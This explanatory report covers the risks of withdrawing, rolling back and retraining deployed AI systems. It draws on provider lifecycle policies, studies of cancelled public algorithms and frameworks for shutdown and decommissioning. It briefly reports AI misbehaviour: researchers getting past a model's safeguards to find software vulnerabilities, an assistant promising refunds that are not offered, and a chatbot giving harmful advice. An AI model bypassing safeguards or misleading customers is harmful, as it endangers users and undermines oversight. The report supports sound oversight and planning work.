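# Risks of retiring, rolling back and retraining deployed AI systems

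## What it means to retire, roll back or retrain a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people or other software already use for real work, such as a hospital's transcription tool or the assistant on a shop's website. Withdrawal means taking the system or one version of it out of use, whether by the owner's plan or because an outside event forced it. Rolling back means returning to an older version, and retraining means training the current version further. All these changes affect the system's dependents, which are any software, organisations, procedures or people that rely on its outputs, whether or not the owner knows about them.

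Many of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model again. Most businesses do not have the weights and instead send requests over the internet to a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) calls this the dominant arrangement for production applications.

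### Three operations on one assistant

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant that answers questions about deliveries and refunds. The shop built the chat window and wrote the instructions, and a provider runs the model.

After retirement, the model no longer answers. The shop's code still sends each customer's question but gets back an error message. Whether customers notice depends on the shop's fallback, which is its way of getting the work done without the system. The fallback can be another model, simple rules, or staff who answer by hand.

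Rollback means replacing the current version with an earlier one, usually in a hurry. For example, a shop moves its assistant to a newer model, finds a day later that the assistant is promising refunds the shop does not give, and switches back. The shop can do this only until the provider retires the earlier model.

Retraining is any further training of a deployed model. The provider may train the model on new data and publish the result as a new version. The shop may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the shop's own past conversations. Both change the model's weights, which can unintentionally change other behaviour, including safety behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests or not flattering a user's delusions.

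### How a request reaches the model

When a shop's customer types "Where is my refund?", the shop's program adds the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the customer never sees, and perhaps a passage from the returns policy. It sends all of this to the provider's API (application programming interface), which sets the form for requests from other programs. The request also includes the name of a model and sometimes a few settings.

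The name matters more than it looks. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and its purpose, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, is to keep performance and behaviour consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows how quickly an alias can move. The company introduced the alias "chat-latest" on 28 May 2026 and updated the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A shop that used this name would have had four different models in under five months without editing a line of its own code. (OpenAI recommended other models for production use.)

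Developers cannot always tell a snapshot from an alias by its ID. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for a dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same form, is itself a snapshot whose weights never change.

A model's name refers to a set of weights, which belong either to a general base model or to a fine-tuned model that someone has trained further for one purpose. A fine-tuned model depends on the weights of the particular base model it started from. When OpenAI retires a base model, it retires the fine-tuned versions on the same day. The usual remedy would be to fine-tune the successor, but from 6 January 2027 existing customers of OpenAI's self-serve platform will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. Few applications depend on fine-tuned models. Of the 3,931 code changes that Kim examined in open-source projects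 moving off retired models, about 2% involved fine-tuning, and 78% came from applications that relied on prompts alone.

The last layer, which surrounds the weights, includes the router that directs each request, the sampling step that picks the words of the answer, and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests or outputs. Anthropic says that it can change these parts without changing a model's name or weights, and that doing so occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

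Sometimes the difference is more significant. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally and Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. In June 2026 it added a new classifier to Fable 5, which blocks a reported way round the safeguards in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer could get answers from a different model than before while still requesting Fable 5. OpenAI made a more welcome change on 25 September 2026, when it fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but it still advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

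The table sets out what each operation does to the layers of the shop's assistant.

| Layer | Retirement of the model | Rollback by the shop | Retraining by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's code and settings | Shop must name another model and sometimes change settings | Shop restores the old name and settings | No change until the shop adopts the new version |
| System prompt | May need rewriting for the replacement | Shop should restore the old prompt too | May need rewriting |
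| Model name | Snapshot's name stops working | Points to the earlier snapshot again | New snapshot gets a new name; an alias may move to it |
| Weights | Provider stops running them | Earlier weights answer again | Weights change |
| Router, classifiers, sampling | Replacement may have different ones | Provider's current ones stay in place | Provider may change them at the same time |

The bottom row is easy to overlook in a rollback. The shop can restore its code, its prompt and its choice of model, because it controls them, but not the classifiers that the provider ran last month. The restored assistant may therefore differ from the earlier one.

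### The stages of a model's life

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four states. An active model is fully supported. A legacy model will receive no more updates and might be deprecated later. A deprecated model still works but is no longer recommended, and Anthropic names a replacement and sets a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI has three states, Active, Deprecated and Shutdown, with no equivalent of "legacy". AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers the models Amazon resells through its Bedrock service, lists Active, Legacy and End-of-Life.

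These words differ somewhat in meaning. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* defined a deprecated model as one closed to new customers, but the current definition omits that restriction. OpenAI uses "Shutdown" to mean that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, though it says some developers may be able to keep using the model by paying for dedicated capacity. Retirement dates also depend on where a customer buys access. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, so a Claude model can be unavailable through Anthropic's API but still available on Bedrock, or the reverse.

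Here, deprecation means the announcement that a model or service will be retired, and retirement means the moment it stops answering, whatever terms the provider uses. The *Decommission* guidance from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes retiring an AI model from decommissioning, which covers the entire production system. The provider can retire the model inside the shop's assistant, but only the shop can decommission the assistant, with its stored conversations and its connections to the order database.

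### Why providers withdraw models

The ordinary reason for retiring a model is cost, so companies retire models that have nothing wrong with them. Anthropic says in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly linearly with the number of models it serves. If that is right, an old model with few remaining users still takes up capacity that a new one could use. Anthropic listed 18 models as active or deprecated at the start of December 2026, and its deprecation history lists 20 more that it has retired. If cost grows linearly, keeping all 38 available would cost about twice as much as keeping the 18. This estimate assumes that every model costs the same to keep, which is surely false, but Anthropic publishes no figures that would refine it. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity also suggests that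 the obstacle to running an old model is who pays for the hardware.

Safety faults and legal orders can force a company to withdraw a model with little or no notice. OpenAI promises minimum notice periods before retiring a model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. The clearest recent case had elements of both. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions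 on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Whether the fault justified the withdrawal is open to dispute. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, which would mean that switching off Fable 5 removed little danger. But Anthropic also had the most to lose from the order. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 that week faced the same outage whether or not the withdrawal was justified.

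A provider can also withdraw a model from one customer and leave it running for the rest. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would wind down the contract under which Cursor, a tool for programmers, offered its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it was doing this because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Cursor's users could not have learned of this from a lifecycle table, because the models themselves were not being retired.

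### How long a model lasts

The dates in Anthropic's table show roughly how quickly the company retires models. Until recently it put a date in each model's name, and the time from that date to retirement is a reasonable measure of how long a model lasts.

| Model | Date in the name | Retirement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
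| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

OpenAI's schedule shows a similar shortening. The GPT-4o snapshot of August 2024 will have lasted 29 months when it shuts down in January 2027, while the GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 will last 16. Kim cites trackers reporting that model lifespans have fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12. The new range looks too low for general-purpose language models, since no dated one on either company's list lasts less than 12 months. It fits more specialised products better. OpenAI's image model GPT Image 2, for example, is dated April 2026 and shuts down in February 2027, after less than ten months.

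If each model is retired 14 months after release, the shop must change models at least four times in five years, even if it is content with the assistant it has. This assumes the shop adopts each new model on the day it is released. If it waits six months to see how a model performs, it has about eight months left to use it.

### Why no replacement is certain to be equivalent

The program that works out the shop's postage uses a table that gives a price for each weight and destination. A programmer can write a replacement, run both versions on every row and show that they agree. A replacement for the assistant can't be checked this way because no such table exists. The assistant's makers never wrote down the right answer to every message, because training produced its behaviour and customers can type whatever they like.

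Tests can cover only a sample of the requests a deployed assistant will receive. A new model may do better on that sample overall and still produce negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that most measures had improved in a new release but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and gave this as its reason for letting customers stay on a fixed version (quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*).

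Regression testing, the usual safeguard in software, means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken. Kim cites an argument by Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner that hosted language models break the assumptions behind it. The provider decides when the model changes. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the answer, so instructions that the shop refined for the old model may work poorly with the new one. The same question can also get different answers on two runs, so passing a test once is weak evidence that the model will pass it again.

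Ordinary programs also have undocumented behaviour, and Kim notes research showing that changes in it can affect applications that depend on them even when the interface stays the same. But a developer can usually keep using an old version of a software library, while a customer of a hosted model can't keep using it after its retirement date. Only an organisation that holds the weights itself, as users of openly published models do, can be sure of continuing to run the same model. Even then, the model's answers also depend on the prompt, filters and sampling.

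Most operators who replace a model have to estimate how the new one will behave. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes how Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) chose a new model for a commercial question-answering system that handles 5.3 million interactions a month in six regions. They compared candidates on correctness, on when they refused to answer and on how well they kept to the required style, using a limited number of human judgements to calibrate automated scores. Such a comparison can give good grounds for preferring one model to another, but it can miss rare failures. At that volume, a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would turn up about 530 times a month, yet a reviewer who graded 500 randomly chosen answers by hand would have roughly a 95% chance of never seeing it.

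## What the records of past withdrawals show

Most withdrawals leave little public evidence. Anthropic's list of retired models gives dates but does not show how the businesses that used those models coped. *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026), an announcement by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how AI systems are currently decommissioned as opaque, especially in the military. The institute expects to spend two years studying the practice.

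The available evidence comes mainly from controversies. Two studies have collected cases in which a government or company stopped using an automated system, often after public criticism, and a few others have followed a single system past its withdrawal. Many of these systems scored or ranked people and had little in common technically with a language model. The cases are still useful because they show what an organisation has to deal with after it withdraws a system that made decisions.

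### Forty campaigns to switch a system off

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned, in fields such as policing, hiring, healthcare and social media. Owners had abandoned 24 by the time the researchers wrote the paper, and the other 16 were still in use. The researchers found cases through earlier research, web searches, conversations with experts and three databases of AI incidents, and kept those with enough public documentation to build a timeline.

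This was a sensible way to learn how such campaigns unfold, but 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because the sample could include only campaigns that someone had written about. It also excluded systems retired to save money, which is the most common reason for retiring a language model, because the study defines abandonment as a decision to stop due to actual or potential harm.

Johnson and colleagues divide the process into six phases. People discover that a system exists or that it does harm (discovery), gather evidence about it (diagnosis) and publicise their findings (dissemination). The owner answers its critics (dialogue), then repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it (decision). The sixth phase, "death", covers what happens after abandonment. Some cases skip phases or return to earlier ones.

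The US National Eating Disorders Association quickly abandoned its chatbot, Tessa, after a user described on Instagram how it had given her harmful advice. A vice-president of the association first accused her of lying, then retracted the comment after other users objected. The association had dismissed its hotline staff shortly before the complaints began, so the obvious replacements for the bot had already gone.

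Other cases took much longer. Products that people chose to use were withdrawn faster than systems that governments applied to people without their knowledge. Oregon's child-welfare pilot ran for four years before the state halted it, two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Every case that depended on courts or regulators enforcing existing law took significantly longer than the rest. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care benefits had been cut by an algorithm worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

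A system was also harder to withdraw when other steps in an official procedure relied on it, whereas owners could drop a stand-alone chatbot fairly easily. When courts struck down algorithms that assessed people for benefits, officials had to scramble to set up a new process, which included training human assessors.

In most cases where a withdrawn system had been in use, its owner did not review its past decisions. For example, employers did not rescreen job applications that an algorithm had rejected, and agencies did not reopen child-welfare cases they had closed with an algorithm's help. Compensation was rare and uneven. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had severely cut, while hundreds of others in the same position got nothing.

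Some systems also stayed in use elsewhere. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which forecasts where crime will happen, in 2020. Its maker still had contracts with dozens of US cities and changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 it sold intellectual property to another police supplier, which maintains versions of the software. Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one customer dropped it, so their 24 abandoned products include some that were still in use elsewhere.

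These findings rest on public sources, and few owners published their reasons for stopping. This especially weakens the finding that owners rarely revisited old decisions. If an employer quietly invited rejected applicants to reapply, the news would not have reported it, and the researchers would have counted that employer among those that did nothing. The pattern is probably real, because so many cases fit it, but the study cannot measure how common quiet corrections are.

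### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Data Justice Lab research group, identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled by September 2020.

Only 31 of the 61 had been in use, while nine had reached a pilot and three were still in development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that came before any confirmed use. Nobody yet depends on a system that is still being planned, so the 31 are the most relevant to withdrawal.

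The researchers usually recorded more than one reason for each cancellation, with 147 in total, or about 2.4 per system. The most common reason, in 31 cases, was the agency's own doubt that the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical reporting in 24, legal action in 19, and official concern about privacy or fairness in 13. In three cases the company stopped supplying the system, which is the closest parallel in the study to a provider retiring a model. Redden and colleagues could not always establish from desk research which reason was decisive, and they say the influence of the press was particularly hard to isolate.

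The evidence on what happened next comes mainly from 12 longer case studies, for which the team interviewed 23 people. One concerns SyRI, which combined data about Dutch residents to flag addresses for possible welfare and tax fraud. In February 2020 a court ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The government did not appeal and dropped SyRI in April, but the state secretary responsible said she was interested in developing a new instrument for the same purpose.

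Australia's Robodebt scheme took more work to correct. It estimated people's earnings by averaging their income, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work, and sent demands for repayment without a human check. At one point it issued 20,000 notices a week, as many as the previous process had issued in a year. The government paused the automated part in November 2019. It later admitted that almost 400,000 people had paid debts they did not owe, worth A$721 million, and promised refunds. People then complained that the refunds were slow.

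The 61 cases overlap with Johnson and colleagues' 40. Both studies include SyRI, PredPol and a policing pilot in Pittsburgh, so adding their totals would count some systems twice.

### Why incident databases say little about withdrawal

Incident databases can miss withdrawals because they collect real harms that AI systems have caused. Nobody has a reason to write an entry when an owner switches off a system without a scandal. Harm caused by a withdrawal is also easy to miss. If an online shop's assistant stops answering because its model has been retired, customers who lose refunds will probably assume it is an ordinary outage.

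Research on the withdrawal of an AI system can be filed under the harm the system caused while in use. The AI Incident Database has an entry for an algorithm that set A-level exam grades in 2020, and the entry's title describes the lower grades it gave. The database lists *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), a study of what persisted after the exam boards dropped the algorithm, as another report under that entry. Anyone counting entries would therefore count the lower grades but not the effects that persisted after the withdrawal.

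Reporters also tend to stop covering a system once it is withdrawn. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives the example of a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned. The public record describes the tool's bias in detail but contains almost nothing about Amazon's hiring afterwards.

### Six kinds of lasting effect

Frimpong uses "AI debris" to mean anything a system leaves behind that continues to influence an organisation's decisions, reputation or abilities. The paper distinguishes six kinds, each with a question that an auditor could in principle answer from evidence. The last column of the table shows what the paper's two cases contribute.

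| Kind of debris | What remains | Question that identifies it | Evidence from the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the organisation | Are outsiders still sceptical, even if the system never affected them? | Dutch case: the cabinet resigned |
| Accountability | Repairs that nobody owns | Can the organisation name who is responsible for putting things right today? | Dutch case: slow compensation |
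| Capability | Lost skill | Could staff do the task competently today without the system? | Amazon: inferred |
| Data | Contaminated or mislabelled records | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | None |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system's outputs | Does the workflow still assume that those outputs exist? | Amazon: inferred |
| Equity | Unrepaired harm to identifiable people | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? | Dutch case: debt and family separation; Amazon: inferred |

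The questions help separate problems that look alike. Suppose a benefits office switches off a program that scored claims for fraud. Old scores left in claimants' files are data debris, and a compulsory box for the score that remains on the form is procedural debris. If the caseworkers can no longer judge a claim themselves, that is capability debris. Deleting the scores would not remove the box from the form or restore the caseworkers' ability to judge claims.

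In the Dutch case, according to Frimpong, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent, and it treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Citing a parliamentary inquiry, Frimpong reports that the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. Frimpong adds, citing Amnesty International, that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the authority had stopped using the system, and that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress.

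Johnson and colleagues describe the Dutch events differently. They write that the government paid €30,000 to every family that an algorithm had falsely accused. That is compatible with Frimpong's figure only if the government made the remaining payments after 2021, and neither paper shows that it did. They also write that the system the Dutch court stopped had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people. That description fits the childcare algorithm better than SyRI, the system the court actually stopped. SyRI was a separate system run by a different part of government, and Redden and colleagues cite media reports that it found no new cases.

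The harm to Dutch families is well documented, but the algorithm was only part of the cause. It flagged applications, while the authority demanded the money, and the inquiry found that the authority's conduct had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Most of the damage also began while the system was running, and switching it off did not cause the debts or the family separations. The case is good evidence that withdrawing an algorithm does not by itself repair the damage, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm keeps causing harm on its own after withdrawal.

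Amazon's hiring tool is a much weaker test. Frimpong, drawing on a 2018 Reuters report, describes an experimental program, developed between 2014 and 2017, that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It was trained on ten years of mostly male hires, so it marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone, and a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018.

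Nobody outside Amazon audited the tool, and the company has published no account of what followed. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence on Amazon's recruiters is inferred from how such effects usually arise. Three years of seeing the star ratings may have changed how recruiters read a CV, or the recruiters may have largely ignored the ratings. There is evidence of legitimacy, accountability and equity debris across the two cases, but capability and procedural debris remain conjecture, and there is no evidence on data debris.

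### The grades that outlived the algorithm

The 2020 A-levels provide evidence about data. A-levels are school-leaving exams that British boards offer in more than 160 countries, and they largely decide university places. When the pandemic forced the boards to cancel the exams, they asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject without ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades using each school's past results.

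*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues that it was reasonable to consider how a school's past estimates had compared with its exam results, but unfair to make that year's grades follow the school's record so closely, because a grade is supposed to reflect one person's achievement.

Cambridge International, one of the boards, published the adjusted grades on 11 August. After protests around the world, it withdrew them on 17 August and promised that no student would get a grade below their teacher's estimate. The usual view is that this ended the matter. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023), which includes an essay assignment on the episode, states that the algorithm "had no impact on the eventual grades received by students".

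*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022), which drew on interviews with 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, found that a grading algorithm still affected grades after the exam boards dropped it. The algorithm could not work with ties, so the boards had required teachers to rank one student above another even when they thought the two were equally good. All the teachers interviewed said they would have graded differently if they had not had to rank. When the boards dropped the algorithm, they used the estimates teachers had already written to fit the ranking instead of asking for new ones.

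The effect on grades may have been small. All 33 students' grades went up or stayed the same after the change, and the study does not measure how many estimates the ranking changed or by how much. The interviews began about a year after the events, and in the second round the researchers introduced the idea of an "imprint" and then asked people to reflect on it, which may have encouraged them to find one. The teaching material also concerns England, where teachers might have answered differently. Still, the mechanism is simple and the teachers agreed about it, so "no impact" is too strong as a general claim.

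The case also shows that Frimpong's question about data is incomplete. An auditor who asked whether the final grades still contained the algorithm's classifications could truthfully answer no, because teachers had produced the grades. But the algorithm had still influenced the grades through the data that people prepared for it. A better question would cover both the system's outputs and what the organisation collected or changed to feed it.

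In Britain, students could not reach the exam boards, so they blamed their teachers. One teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours on results day. Many students later apologised.

### What a withdrawal record would contain

A useful record would have to cover what happened after a system stopped running and show clearly which facts are unknown. Frimpong's proposed decommissioning protocol would require owners to collect much of this evidence at the time of withdrawal, but for past cases someone has to reconstruct it.

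The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, is a useful case because Redden and colleagues follow it from purchase to aftermath. The state's unemployment agency used it to process claims and look for fraud. MiDAS averaged a claimant's earnings over three months and flagged people whose weekly reports did not match the average, although many of them just worked irregular hours. If a claimant did not answer a notice within ten days, the system automatically demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. The notice went to an email account within the benefits system, not to the claimant's own address.

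The entries below come from Redden and colleagues' account.

| Field | Entry for MiDAS |
|---|---|
| What stopped | Automated fraud decisions; the rest of the system stayed in use |
| Owner and suppliers | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency; FAST Enterprises (main developer), SAS (fraud detection), CSG (project management) |
| Period of automated decisions | October 2013 to late September 2015 |
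| Trigger | Pressure from the US Department of Labor and a federal lawsuit filed in April 2015; unclear which was decisive |
| Notice given to people affected | Not reported |
| Who or what relied on it | Claimants; the agency's penalty fund, which rose from $3.1 million in 2010–11 to $68.8 million in September 2014 |
| Fallback | Employees verify fraud allegations; a 2017 state law requires manual fraud detection |
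| Staff able to do the work by hand | Not reported |
| Past decisions | About 40,000 false accusations; in March 2020 a legal clinic's director estimated that the state was still pursuing close to 20,000 people |
| Redress | Agency apologised in January 2017; lawsuits for compensation still open |
| Records the system created or changed | Damaged credit reports; state of the agency's own files not reported |
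| Person responsible for what remains | None named |
| Date of the information | September 2020, with some later additions; published September 2022 |

Michigan kept using most of the software, so an entry that gave only "withdrawn, September 2015" would be wrong about most of it. The entry would also leave out the people whose wages the state was still taking four and a half years later. Even in this unusually well-documented case, the fields for notice and staffing are blank, and the next agency to switch off such a system would especially need that information.

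## Deciding to withdraw a system and drawing up the plan

When Michigan stopped making fraud decisions automatically, employees took over the checks. The decision to withdraw a system is harder when the owner's staff cannot take on the work, because switching off even a faulty system can do more harm than leaving it on for a while.

### Two harms at one insurer

Suppose an insurer receives 40,000 claims a day. An assistant built on a hosted model reads each claim and sends it to a team, such as motor, water damage or injury. The provider announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. In the same week, the insurer's quality reviewers find that the assistant sends 0.5% of claims, or 200 a day, to the wrong team.

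The insurer could switch the assistant off at once and have staff sort the claims. But staff can sort only 30,000 a day, so the queue would grow by 10,000 claims every day. After the full 60 days, 600,000 claims would be waiting, and a new one would take 20 days to reach a team. Staff also misroute 1% of the claims they sort, or 300 a day. Over the 60 days they would misroute 18,000 claims, compared with 12,000 if the insurer kept the faulty assistant.

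Withdrawing the assistant from only some claims may be better than either option. Suppose 8,000 water-damage claims arrive each day and account for 160 of the 200 daily errors. Staff could sort those claims by hand while the assistant handles the rest.

| Option | Claims misrouted per day | Claims added to the queue per day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the assistant for everything | 200 | 0 |
| Switch it off and sort by hand | 300 | 10,000 |
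| Sort only water damage by hand, if most errors are there | 120 | 0 |
| Sort only water damage by hand, if errors are spread evenly | 240 | 0 |

Restricting the assistant helps only if the insurer knows where the assistant's errors are concentrated. If they are spread evenly, the same split leads to more mistakes, because staff make them more often than the assistant does.

An error count also gives every misrouted claim equal weight, but the assistant's errors may do more or less harm than those made by staff. If delaying one claim by a day counts as 1 unit of harm and a claim misrouted by staff counts as 10, the first day of a shutdown causes 3,000 units of harm from errors and 10,000 from delay. Each of the assistant's 200 errors would have to cause 65 units of harm for the two options to be equal. By the fifth day, with 50,000 claims waiting, each would have to cause 265. Errors that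 bad are possible, for instance if the assistant is sending urgent injury claims to an inbox nobody reads. That could justify a one-day shutdown to fix the fault, but a two-week shutdown would need much stronger reasons.

### The range of responses

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a company can do when it discovers a danger in a model it has already released. The paper is written for developers of the most capable models and focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. The company can block particular users or admit only approved ones, limit how many requests people send, filter or remove particular capabilities, forbid particular uses, or shut the model down. Shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, or destroying the model and its data, which is irreversible.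 *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on this work, keeps the same range of measures and adds that they depend on continuous logging and on thresholds set beforehand.

O'Brien and colleagues want the milder measures ready because a shutdown is more likely to break customers' applications, which in some industries could lead to deaths. They expect this problem to grow as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many applications to depend on it.

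All these measures require the company to control access to the model. The insurer controls only its own application, so its options differ somewhat.

**Keeping the system** is defensible if the fallback is worse and the owner sets a date to review the decision. *Manage*, part of the AI risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledges that a system can perform differently than intended without increasing risk.

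On the day it finds the fault, the insurer can **restrict** the assistant by taking it off water-damage claims. This option needs the least preparation, but it uses staff time for as long as the restriction lasts.

**Retraining** can remove the cause of a fault, but it takes time, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a repair needs testing in case it has created new problems. It makes little sense here because the insurer's model will stop responding in 60 days.

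Rolling back to an earlier version is often the quickest remedy, if one is still available and does not have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues also allow for withdrawing previous versions when it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem.

The insurer eventually has to **replace** the model, because it is about to lose it and still needs its claims sorted. This is difficult because the insurer knows the old model's error rate but does not yet know the new one's.

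**Retirement without a replacement** suits a system whose work nobody needs, or one that never did the work properly. Some agencies in Redden and colleagues' study doubted their own systems, and if they were right, they had little to replace.

The insurer's calculation does not apply to catastrophic risks. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, 10,000 delayed insurance claims would be a very weak reason not to shut it down.

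### Thresholds, and who can act on them

O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented emergency in which a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. About 15% of answers are affected at first, rising to about 30% over the next hour. Most answers go straight to other programs, so people see only about one in ten of the bad ones, and only those can be marked as unsatisfactory. If more than 3% of all responses are marked this way, the company automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers.

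This limit is much looser than it looks. If the company measures the 3% as a share of all responses, and people report every bad answer they see, the limit takes effect only when about 30% of answers are wrong. The insurer would have the same problem if it relied on complaints. If one in ten affected customers complained, 200 misrouted claims a day would look like 20. The insurer should instead base its threshold on a random sample of claims that reviewers check every day.

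The essential customers in the example keep their access, but about 15% of the answers they get are still wrong. Exempting them therefore makes sense only where a wrong answer does less harm than no answer. A power company might prefer to stay connected if its staff read every answer before acting on it, but probably should not if it lets the model operate equipment.

In the story, the security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader orders a full shutdown without asking anyone, which the response plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to pause production, but they make no general recommendation about how companies should divide the authority to order a shutdown.

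Giving everyone the power to pause works best when a pause causes little disruption. While the insurer's old model is still running, any supervisor should be able to pause the move to the new one, because claims go back to the old model. After day 60, staff must sort claims by hand during a pause, and the queue grows by 10,000 a day. The decision to pause should then belong to the head of claims or a named deputy, one of whom must always be reachable.

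Owners also have reasons to wait too long. O'Brien and colleagues list lost revenue, damage to reputation and customers lost to less careful competitors. Contracts that promise a minimum level of service can add pressure to bring a dangerous model back, so they suggest including exceptions for emergencies. They also suggest that AI companies could pool the losses from forced withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

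The people who bought or built a system may defend it because of what it cost. NIST's *Govern* describes making testers independent of developers and having them report through the risk department, partly to counter this sunk-cost reasoning. At the insurer, the quality reviewers should report the error rate directly to the head of claims, not through the team that runs the assistant.

### What standards and laws require

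NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, has two provisions on withdrawal. GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures to phase out systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. MANAGE 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to bypass or switch off a system whose results do not fit its intended use, and for clear responsibility for using them.

The guidance on MANAGE 2.4 gives five situations in which an owner may need to do this:

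- The system has reached the end of its life.
- Its risks exceed what the organisation has decided to tolerate.
- An adequate repair is beyond the organisation's capacity.
- The feasible repairs would not meet legal or other standards.
- Monitoring has revealed an approaching danger that nobody can fix in time.

Most of these concern whether a repair is possible, which is a better test than whether the system has a fault. But elsewhere the same guidance repeatedly advises owners to decommission systems that exceed their risk tolerance, without mentioning what would replace them. If the insurer had set its tolerance at 0.4% of claims, following that advice literally would mean replacing a system that has a 0.5% error rate with a fallback that has a 1% error rate and a queue. The guidance on GOVERN 1.7 is more careful and warns that terminating systems indiscriminately can itself increase risk.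 A sensible way to reconcile the two is to apply the same tolerance to the fallback before switching to it.

NIST also says that a decommissioning policy typically covers users' concerns, business continuity, connected systems, legal duties to keep data, possible future investigations, and migration to a replacement. The policy should state where the organisation will store the old system and for how long. NIST is revising the framework and will update this guidance afterwards, so the wording may change.

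The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) is firmer, making all seven of its decommissioning criteria mandatory for the agencies it covers. Under Statement 40, an agency must specify which components it is shutting down or reusing, and why. It must analyse the effects on its operations, the people involved and its legal obligations, and tell those affected about the schedule, the reasons and the alternatives.

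The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* covers the shutdown. It requires an agency retiring a system to keep compliance records, including any it creates during the retirement, and to disable, wipe or repurpose the computing resources. An addendum from the Digital Transformation Agency extends this to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, and covers each agent's processes, memory, tools and logs. The order of work matters because the logs an agency removes may contain records it has to keep. Statement 42 requires the agency to update its documentation after the shutdown.

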